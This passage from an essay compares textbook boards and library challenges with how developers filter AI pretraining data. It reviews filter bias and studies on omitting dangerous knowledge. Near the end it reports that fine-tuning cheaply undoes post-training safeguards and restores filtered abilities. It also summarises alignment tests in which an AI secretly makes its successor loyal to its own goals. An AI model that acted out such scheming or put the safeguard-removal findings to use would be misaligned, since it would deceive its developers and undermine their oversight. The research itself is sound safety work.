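# Who should decide what goes into AI pretraining data? Lessons from textbook boards, library challenges and the courts

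## What do textbook disputes and training data have in common?

School authorities and developers of AI language models both choose texts for others to learn from. On 26 June 2026, the Texas State Board of Education approved around 200 works, including Bible passages, as required reading for the state's more than five million public school pupils, according to the Associated Press' *Texas Board Approves Bible Passages as Required Reading in Public Schools* (2026). Elementary schools will start using the list in 2030. In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues described in *OPEN-1B* how they chose the texts for a small language model at the company Gensyn. From one large collection of web pages, they kept those that an automated classifier had scored 3 or higher for educational value, which removed about three quarters of the collection.

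The Texas vote ended a week of meetings that ran as late as 2 a.m. and drew nearly 500 speakers, the Texas Tribune reported. But Gensyn, which is unusually forthcoming, described its threshold in one clause of a technical report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models.

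Americans have argued for a century over who may choose texts for other people's children, and they have ended up with state boards, library procedures and a body of case law. Whether any of these could govern the choice of training data depends first on how similar that choice is to choosing texts for children.

### What pretraining is

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Gensyn's model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the documents in its training data average 1,356 tokens, or roughly a thousand English words.

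During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developers feed the model an enormous body of such text, called the pretraining data or corpus. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billion or more numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. These adjustments add up over hundreds of billions of tokens. The loss figures that Donaghy and colleagues give imply that, on text held back from training, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 1 in 730 early in the run to about 1 in 13 at the end. The model picks up both facts about photosynthesis and opinions about the Civil War from the corpus, without anyone typing them in. That is why curation, the choice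 of which texts go in and how heavily each kind counts, matters. Gensyn's quality filter, with its cut-off at 3, is one such choice.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers get that behaviour from post-training, in which they train the model on worked examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters prefer. Pretraining is much the larger stage. For example, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. Its developers used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The institute's own account, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports that the base model took over 90% of all the computing.

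A larger volume of data does not necessarily have more influence on a model, though. Tuning strongly affects a model's tone and what it refuses to do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in ability to tuning and to extra computing when the model is used.

### Who chooses what American pupils read

The United States has no national curriculum. The U.S. Department of Education says Congress barred it from controlling curricula, textbooks or library resources except where a law authorises it to. About 92% of the money for elementary and secondary schools came from non-federal sources in 2012–13, according to the department's *Federal Role in Education*.

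According to Education Week (2024), state lawmakers and local school boards largely decide what schools teach. The state sets standards, and a school district, usually with its own elected board, runs the schools of a town or county. Teachers and librarians make most of the daily choices in each school. Antero Garcia, president of the National Council of Teachers of English, told the Associated Press that educators in districts and schools usually pick what pupils read. A mandatory statewide reading list departs from that practice.

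People often confuse several kinds of document in these disputes. A curriculum standard states what pupils should know or be able to do by the end of a course; it names a topic, such as the causes of the Civil War, without supplying a text. A textbook supplies the text, which a commercial publisher has usually written to fit the standards. Required reading is a named work that every pupil in a grade must read. The Texas list includes *Charlotte's Web* and excerpts from the Book of Job, according to CBS News' *Texas board approves adding Bible stories to required reading*. The Texas State Board of Education (2026) announced new social studies standards and the reading list in a single statement, but they were separate decisions. *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting* (Cave, 2026) lists instructional materials as another item on that week's agenda.

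Pupils have to learn what the standards name, work through the textbook and read the assigned works, but they don't have to borrow library books. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Long Island school board's removal of books from its school libraries. Justice William Brennan was careful to limit the case to library books because they are "optional rather than required reading".

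### Where the two choices resemble each other

In both settings, a few people choose formative texts for many others who have no part in the choice. The Texas board of education has fifteen members, and the state has more than five million pupils. For language models, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that a small group of engineers decides which sources count as trustworthy and which as harmful. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares this process to religious authorities deciding which writings belonged in scripture. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people who use the finished model have little control over these decisions. Many people whose web pages are in the corpus do not know they are there. Pupils have slightly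 more influence, since their parents can vote for board members.

The people who make these choices can also be hard to identify. Gensyn's team did little filtering of its own and relied on the filtering that the makers of four public datasets had already done, so its cutoff of 3 applied only to text that other people had already selected. Similarly, a district that buys a textbook inherits the publisher's omissions.

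Reading lists and training corpora both have limited space. English teachers told the Texas board that the proposed books would take up most of the roughly 36 teaching weeks in a year, so a work on the list is likely to push another one out. A corpus holds far more, but computing costs money, so developers limit how many tokens they train on. The Olmo 3 team had over 9 trillion tokens available and trained on 5.93 trillion. The team also gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share of the web text than they had in the original pool, which left a smaller share for other subjects overall.

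Omissions are also hard to notice, especially in training data. During the June meetings the Texas board removed the requirement that high school pupils learn about the American Revolution in their US history course, then restored it on the Thursday. Its chairman, Aaron Kinsey, said members had made mistakes in late-night sessions. Someone caught the omission because the subject is famous and the document is short enough to read. A pretraining corpus is too large to check that way. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion web documents, and their final mix contains 3.87 billion documents from all sources, less than 2% of the starting number. Spam and duplicates explain much of the loss, but no one can tell from the remaining documents whether the rest included somebody's only written account of something. Researchers find such gaps by testing the filters. Ziems and colleagues cite a test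 in which quality filters built on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

### Where they differ

Scale is the most obvious difference. A Texas board member could read all 200 works within a year or two. Spending one minute on each document in Olmo 3's final mix would take a person more than 7,000 years, working day and night. People can therefore judge a corpus's rules, samples and results, but not every document in it. The developers of Olmo 2, the previous model in the series, took the web pages that a classifier had ranked in the top 10% for quality, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) recounts, so no one had to judge individual pages.

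A school board is also part of government. It meets in public, answers to voters and must respect the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech and religion from the state. Private companies assemble the training data for most of the leading models, and the First Amendment does not restrain them. Unlike most pupils, their customers can leave, but customers can't decide to leave over the training data unless they know what is in it.

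Texans who dislike the reading list can vote against the members who passed it, but no election includes everyone who uses AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Even if they could all vote, they probably wouldn't agree on much, because an account of a war that seems fair to voters in one country may look like propaganda to voters in the country next door.

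A pupil can also see who wrote a text. The Texas list pairs Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* with Margaret Thatcher's eulogy for Ronald Reagan, and a pupil who knows that Thatcher was a Conservative prime minister can discount her praise accordingly. Pretraining mixes its sources. Gensyn's software joins documents together and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so about three average documents share a window, and training on them all adjusts the same weights. Someone who later asks a model about Reagan may get sentences influenced by Thatcher, a fan site and a hostile blog, with no author named. Some products add links, but these usually lead to pages the system looked up when the user asked, rather than to the text the model learned from.

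### Is a corpus more like a textbook or a library?

The answer matters because American courts have treated classrooms and school libraries differently. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Island Trees School District v. Pico (1982)* summarizes the reasoning in the Long Island case: a school board's wide discretion over the classroom does not extend to the library, because a library is a place for "voluntary inquiry".

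The argument for comparing training data to a textbook rather than a library is that the material is compulsory. A model cannot skip a document. Whatever developers put into the training run changes the weights, and they also decide how many times the model goes over it. Users have no choice either, since they get a single blended answer and cannot browse the sources behind it. Textbook readers likewise get one account, which a few people have condensed from many sources.

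In other ways, a corpus is more like a library than a textbook. Both libraries and corpora contain thousands of contradictory versions of the same event, which no textbook does. An engineer who keeps a web page is not endorsing it, just as a librarian does not vouch for every book the library buys. Users also behave more like library patrons than pupils, because they ask about what interests them instead of reading an assigned chapter. A model that has learned from several sides of a dispute can explain each of them. People who think of a corpus this way will worry mostly about removals and will want developers to be slow to make them.

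Developers assemble a corpus much as librarians build a collection, in bulk and by general criteria. But the model is trained on the whole corpus, and its users get only a digest. They can't check the selection the way a patron who distrusts the librarian can, by browsing the shelves. The library therefore seems the better guide to how people might select data, and the textbook the better guide to how much is at stake when they do it badly. Librarians can be relaxed about bad books because readers are free to ignore them, but a developer who takes the same attitude leaves users with no similar way to avoid bad data.

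### Capture, chilling effects and legitimacy

Capture means that a narrow interest controls a public decision that ought to constrain or balance it. In the Island Trees district, where the *Pico* case began, three board members came back from a conference of a conservative parents' group with lists of objectionable books, and within months the board ordered those books off the shelves. (Voters had elected the board, so its defenders could call the same events representation.)

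A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, or a lawful choice of book, because they fear complaints or punishment. In June the Texas board debated but did not pass a rule requiring teachers to post online any book from outside the state list, so that parents could review it before it was assigned. A teacher under such a rule might well decide that assigning a novel from outside the list was not worth the trouble.

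A legitimate decision gives the people who lose a reason to accept it. The Island Trees school board appointed four parents and four staff members to read the disputed books. It then rejected most of their advice and, as the U.S. Supreme Court recorded, gave no reasons. Steven Pico and four other students sued the board.

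## Who chooses pretraining data now, and what do their filters remove?

Suppose a small clinic publishes a web page of sexual-health advice. A language model will learn from the page only if the page passes a series of automated checks, and different people decide what each check lets through. The Allen Institute described its checks in *Olmo 3*. Other developers who publish their methods use much the same checks, though not always in the same order.

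### From the web to a pool of candidates

A web page first has to be in a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that software collects by following links. Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public copies go back more than a decade. The Olmo team used 104 of these copies, up to the end of 2024. So Common Crawl makes the first selection, along with site owners, who can ask crawlers to stay away.

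Next, a program compares the page's address with a blocklist of sites known for spam or pornography. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CuraWeb* that the Chinese company Meituan combined public blocklists with its own rules and removed 2.3 billion documents, 5.5% of what it had at that point. A blocklist applies to whole sites, so if someone has listed the clinic as an adult site, the program removes its advice page whatever the page contains.

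The Olmo team then used simple rules to drop pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, or that had too many symbols and too few letters. A language classifier kept only English pages, so it would remove a Spanish version of the clinic's page. (*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept English and Chinese.) Together with the blocklist, these steps removed 84.6% of Olmo's 252.6 billion documents.

Small changes to these neutral-seeming rules can greatly change how many documents are kept. Li and colleagues calculated that a standard set would have kept only 32.6% of their documents. When they dropped five of the rules, loosened three and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code, they kept 87.3%, a difference of more than 21 billion documents. One of the old rules required a high proportion of letters in order to catch garbled pages, but it also removed mathematics, because formulas contain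 few letters.

Deduplication comes next. The Olmo team deleted 67% of the remaining documents as exact copies and then 23% of the rest as near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled version of each. If the clinic had adapted its text from a national health leaflet, one version would survive, and it might not be the clinic's. Engineers remove copies because a model gains little from seeing the same text more than a handful of times. But this also removes a sign of quality, since people tend to copy better pages more often. Deduplication left the Olmo team with 9.7 billion documents.

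### How a program learns what good text is

To build a quality classifier, developers collect one set of texts they regard as good and another of ordinary web pages. They train a small program to tell the two apart, adjusting the weight it gives to words and phrases until documents from the good set reliably get high scores. Then they run it on billions of pages. The clinic's score is an estimate of how likely its page is to have come from the good set, so it depends heavily on who chose the texts in that set.

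Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt two classifiers of this kind, following the method OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Each was trained on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random ones. The first used Wikipedia articles as its good documents and removed 15% of the sentences under study. The second used OpenWebText and removed 45%. Reddit users in effect set the second filter's standard of quality, because OpenWebText is a collection of pages they had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

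The Olmo team's examples of good text were exchanges with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. That choice partly followed the one made for DCLM, an earlier public dataset. A page that answers a question clearly should do well by this standard, which helps the clinic, but a diary or a poem might not.

Gensyn's cut-off of 3 applies to a different kind of classifier, one that scores "educational value". *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the instructions behind it. The makers of the FineWeb-Edu dataset asked Meta's Llama 3, a large model, to give each page in a sample of web pages up to five points for usefulness in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page must introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula" to earn a third point, and contain nothing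 "non-educational or complex" to earn a fifth. Running Llama on the whole web would have cost too much, so the makers trained a far smaller model to imitate its scores.

School boards fight over what belongs in a curriculum, but the instructions given to Llama mention curricula without naming a country or state, so its scores depended on whatever it had learned about schools. The reading level also matters, and a clinic's web page could lose points for being written for adults, even if it is accurate.

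These scores also depend on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping the facts the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. The score for a review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76. The researchers then asked students to score 100 pages using the original instructions, and the students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot with rewording, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes a different classifier that treated shortness as a sign of quality.

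### Harm filters and the final mix

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out. Some developers used only sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia, or picked pages by an outside signal such as Reddit votes. Others relied on quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists or site blocklists. A few involved people in the selection, as when the developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, held events where groups of language researchers listed websites to include. Some said only that they filtered according to their own safety policies.

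The standards in these filters often come from unexpected sources. Google's C4 corpus used a list of sexual vocabulary from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. The list includes "sex", one of the words Stranisci and Hardmeier matched most often, so the filter would reject the clinic's page. Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 500,000 sample documents on writing, coherence, safety and other qualities, then trained a small model to reproduce the scores. It dropped every document that scored too low on any one of four of these qualities, which removed 11 billion of its 34.2 billion documents. The Chinese company thus filtered its corpus by a standard of safety taken from an American company's model. Developers can train similar classifiers to remove dangerous technical knowledge.

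If the clinic's page gets through all these steps, someone still has to decide how much it counts. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. It set the proportions of the topics by training many tiny models on different mixtures and measuring how well each one did on a set of test questions. It used the results to derive a formula that predicts scores from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. Within a topic, the best pages could count up to seven times, and the worst were left out.

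The team had chosen tests that prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code, which explains why those subjects' share of the final mix grew so much. When it used tests that emphasized other abilities, the best mixture changed. Whoever picks the tests therefore has much the same power over a corpus as a state has over textbooks when it writes the standards that publishers must meet. Weights can also arise by accident. Donaghy and colleagues left the overlap between their two web datasets in place, which doubled the weight of any page that appeared in both.

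### Whose text goes missing

Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured whom the filters affect. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 web crawl, used software to find people's names, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed. In it, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

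| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (sexual terms) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
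| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Nearly every harm filter removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men of the same origin, and none removed a smaller share. The quality filters removed far more text across all groups, and they affected men more than women.

Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering. The harshest harm filter, the Shutterstock list, would lower that to about 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to nearly 25%. The imbalance in the original web pages is much larger than anything the harm filters add, although Wikidata's underrepresentation of women exaggerates it. The filters' makers intended some of the removals, such as those of pornographic actors, the occupation the harm filters removed most often among Western women.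 Other removals are plainly mistakes, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the most common matches for the HateBase list.

Quality filters do little to keep out abusive text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

The study could count only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. For everyone else, researchers have to look for words that describe a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) did this by running sentences from Common Crawl through four harm filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people (those who are not transgender). Meta's guardrail flagged 38.1%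 against 21.5%, and the other two guardrails showed similar gaps. The slur list flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, 3.5% against 5.7%.

The team calculated these figures only within a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not mean that filtering would remove three quarters of all writing about transgender people. The set also skews the comparison between filters. If the other filters rarely flag sentences about transgender people, most of those in the set will be there because the Shutterstock list flagged them, which alone would make its rate look high. The guardrail results are harder to dismiss, but guardrails are not used to choose pretraining data.

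The team then asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping skin to examine a wart, but one student wanted to keep it because people with warts might need it. The clinic's page could likewise be flagged even though people might need it.

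There were only two students, and the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters go wrong on the web. The students also saw single sentences, whereas developers often judge whole documents. The filters were old, with the slur list dating from 2017 and the newest of the four from 2024. I find the students' reasons more informative than the percentage.

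They wanted to remove 41 sentences because these treated sex workers as commodities. They wanted to keep 22 others, including some very similar advertisements, because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Better software cannot settle this kind of disagreement over what to remove.

Filters can also remove text because of how it is written. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use, than the English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a source of good text. Google's C4 corpus exists both with and without its word list applied. By the paper's counts, the list removed about 37% of the documents that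 the researchers' software had identified as African American Language, against about 8% of all documents.

That software is the study's weak point. Three native speakers checked documents from C4 and found features of the variety in fewer than a third of those the software had labeled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 16 filters were tested on documents selected at the same level of confidence, so some of what the test measured may be the filters reasonably rejecting junk. The researchers also point out that transcripts of everyday Black speech are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

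### The case for filtering

Developers have good reason to filter, because unfiltered web text makes worse models. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a small German-language model performed worst when trained on the text its developers' filters had rejected. In the Olmo team's trials, small models trained on the chosen mixture did worse than those trained on the natural mixture on only 13 of 54 tasks.

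The evidence supports removing bad text more strongly than it supports keeping only the best. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality filters help because they discard bad text, not because the remaining text resembles the examples of good text. Meituan's results are consistent with this. The company designed its corpus to cover more of the web than stricter collections do, and models trained on it scored 1.8% better on average.

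All these results depend on benchmarks, though, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the usual ones contain hardly any African American Language. If so, a developer could remove all of it from the training data and see no drop in the scores.

Some material is also removed for legal reasons. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere. The bans mainly cover images, but some countries extend them to text. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) used keyword blocklists to remove such material and obscene text from *MixtureVitae*, a corpus they designed to carry little legal risk. They favoured public-domain and openly licensed text to avoid copyright claims. They also removed English Wikipedia's biographies of living people, in case the subjects objected to a model's errors about them. Librarians do something similar when they decide not to order a book to avoid a complaint.

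Filtering for privacy takes finer judgement. For its collection of academic PDFs, the Olmo team asked whether each document was of a type that people mean to publish. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper belongs in a corpus. The team used human annotators to work out which types to exclude, then had Google's Gemma models sort the documents, which removed 4.9% of them.

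### What the leading developers disclose

The Allen Institute's openness is unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that technical reports have become vaguer about filtering over time. Google released C4 in both filtered and unfiltered form, so outsiders could see what the filters removed. Google's later report on the Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content. Their survey lists GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports did not mention a strategy for harmful text.

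The 2026 documents are not much more specific. In June, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's training, abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It describes the filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification", which does not specify what the classifiers remove.

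OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source in the summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that it prepared under the European Union's AI Act. It describes the other public datasets only by type, and says it filters for quality and safety and removes duplicates. The company also tries to exclude sites that mainly collect personal information, sites known for spam or illegal material, and content that violates its own policies, according to a privacy document (OpenAI, 2025).

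None of these statements gives a blocklist, a set of good examples, a threshold or a removal rate. There are respectable reasons to keep some of this private. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could exploit a classifier's weaknesses to get their text into a corpus, and a published classifier is easier to study. But secrecy also limits outside researchers to auditing the filters of open projects, many of them years old. The clinic cannot find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic kept its page.

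## How much do the chosen texts shape a pupil or a model?

Who chooses the texts matters little unless those texts have a lasting effect on pupils, or an effect on models that survives tuning. The effect on pupils is hard to test because a region with conservative textbooks usually has conservative parents too, and either could explain why its pupils think differently from others. Economists therefore look for places where an authority changed the text abruptly, and compare pupils who just caught the change with pupils who just missed it. With models, researchers can run an experiment by training the same model twice on different text.

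### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced the politics textbooks in senior high schools, with the open aim of changing what pupils believed. One author of the new books wrote that the text "will influence an entire generation of young people". Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils starting high school got the new books, so two pupils a year apart in the same school could study different three-year courses.

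Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Within each province that switched to the new textbooks, they compared students from before and after the change. They then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not yet switched. Suppose trust in officials rose by 5 points in a province that introduced the new books, and by 1 point over the same years in provinces that kept the old ones. The estimated effect would be 4 points. This method accounts for permanent differences between provinces and for anything that changed young people's views nationwide.

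Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. The government had wanted all of these changes. They were modest, at around 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary among students. The researchers also calculated a persuasion rate: of the people who would not otherwise have held a view, the share who took it up after reading the books. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. An earlier study had put the rate for Fox News at 3–8%.

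The textbooks had no significant effect on students' sense of national identity or their voting and political activity. Students' views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to what the government wanted. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests that the books shifted opinions on the subjects they covered without making students more trusting overall. But students who had read the more sceptical account of markets were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds.

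Only 18.6% of the students invited to the survey answered it, and some may have given safe answers. But 65% of respondents rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, so many were willing to be critical. The team later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored the first survey. Eight of the 12 measures moved in the same direction as in the first survey, which is only moderately reassuring. It is also hard to say whether Peking University students are typical. They are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. The textbooks had an effect even though the students knew that the Communist Party shaped the books and could read other views online.

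### Evolution in American classrooms

American evidence comes from science standards, which state boards of education vote on. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15, including Texas, reduced it. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, Arold (2022) used earlier reviewers' scores of each state's standards, which ran from 0 (no coverage or creationist coverage) to 1 (very thorough coverage), and compared neighbouring year groups much as the China study did. He argues that the exact year of a reform depended on election calendars and board members' terms rather than a sudden change in local opinion.

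Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the share of evolution questions that pupils answered correctly at the end of high school by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32%. It raised the share of adults who agreed that humans developed from earlier species by 33.3 points, in a sample where 58% agreed. It also made people 0.035 percentage points more likely to work in the life sciences, which is equal to 23% of the average because so few people work in the field.

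The direction of the effect on belief is much more certain than its size, which looks too large next to the effect on knowledge. The estimate comes from a survey of about 1,800 people, and Arold's significance test implies a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The estimate is also for a reform that moves from one end of the scale to the other, and in his model a reform that covered half the scale would have half the effect.

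As in China, the effects were largely confined to the subject taught. Pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics did not change, and neither did adults' religious or political attitudes. Belief in evolution changed a lot among people raised as mainline Protestants, whose views on it tend to be moderate. It changed less among those raised as Evangelicals or without a religion, many of whom had probably learned a firm view at home.

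Older research casts more doubt on the effect of standards. A review published by the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution, found that many biology teachers endorsed or even taught creationism regardless of their state's standards. Belin and Kisida (2014) found no evidence that states with better science standards had higher science achievement. Public acceptance of evolution was a stronger predictor of achievement.

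These findings conflict with Arold's less than they seem to. He also found no gain in science generally, only in knowledge of evolution. If many teachers ignore the standards, his figures include classrooms where little changed, so the lessons themselves probably have a larger effect than he measured. But the older work does show that a board can change the standards without changing what happens in every classroom. A developer doesn't have this problem, because the training software uses whatever text it gets.

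### Leaving facts out of a model

The most thorough test of leaving material out of a language model's training data concerns biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus. For others, they first removed documents on the dangerous topics, using an automated search for relevant vocabulary and, in some versions, a classifier that checked the documents the search had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

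To measure the result safely, the team used questions on related but fairly harmless biology. When the test did not list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team had deliberately removed too much, about 8% of the documents with the strictest filter, and warns that this may have had effects that standard benchmarks miss.

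The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after pretraining. Companies often fine-tune models on their own harmless documents, and the knowledge would probably stay missing when they do.

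It does not survive a user who supplies the facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. When a filtered model got the relevant summary along with the question, it answered well. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. A model that can search the web may therefore make up for some of what its corpus lacked, if it looks in the right place. (For dangerous facts this may matter less than it seems, since a person could run the same search without the model.)

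The team also tried adding false documents on the dangerous topics, expecting them to mislead the model. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text that reads like biology helped the models guess well on multiple-choice questions.

In an October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested the same idea on models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

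The loss also grew with model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Two other 2026 studies, which the team reviews, report the same trend in ordinary language models. The trend matters because the leading models are far larger than any in these studies.

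The two teams' experiments seem to agree more than their conclusions about the durability of filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost ability by fine-tuning on the removed proteins, at a cost of no more than about $80 in computing even for the largest model, and concluded that filtering is not durable. They also estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs in the earlier study would cost only about $50. Filtering withstands far more fine-tuning than other safeguards do, but that much fine-tuning is still inexpensive.

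The greater obstacle is finding the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost their makers over $200,000. Someone who badly wants a dangerous ability back may pay for that, but nobody is likely to do the same for a dialect or a local history that a quality filter removed by accident.

### Texts about AI and how a model behaves

People worry that a bad textbook will teach children bad behaviour as well as false facts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text can similarly affect how a model behaves. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that lie or seize power, and a model tuned to act as an AI assistant might draw on them for its idea of how assistants behave.

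The team trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and fiction, written by other models. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

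The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training, picked the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want.

| What the model had read about AI | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
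|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%. The first and third models scored close to this, so they may have had little settled tendency either way, and their scores are weak evidence that science fiction made them behave badly. The clearest result is the drop to 9%. It also carried over to scenarios for which the team had written no documents, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

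Much of this survived post-training. The team tuned all four models in the same way and tested them again. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to correct. When they added text about badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after tuning.

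But the tuning was lighter than leading developers use, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power. More intensive tuning aimed at those problems might close much of the 25-point gap. The scenarios were also simple, and a model that chooses the right answer on a two-option test may not behave well over a long task. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

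### Political leanings

The evidence on political opinions is weaker because no one has run an experiment of this size on them. Xu and colleagues compared eight models with five public corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases, including cases on abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. At least 1,500 Americans had already given their views on each case in a political survey. In one case, the Court ruled that New York could not limit attendance at religious services during the pandemic. About 54% of respondents agreed with the ruling, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

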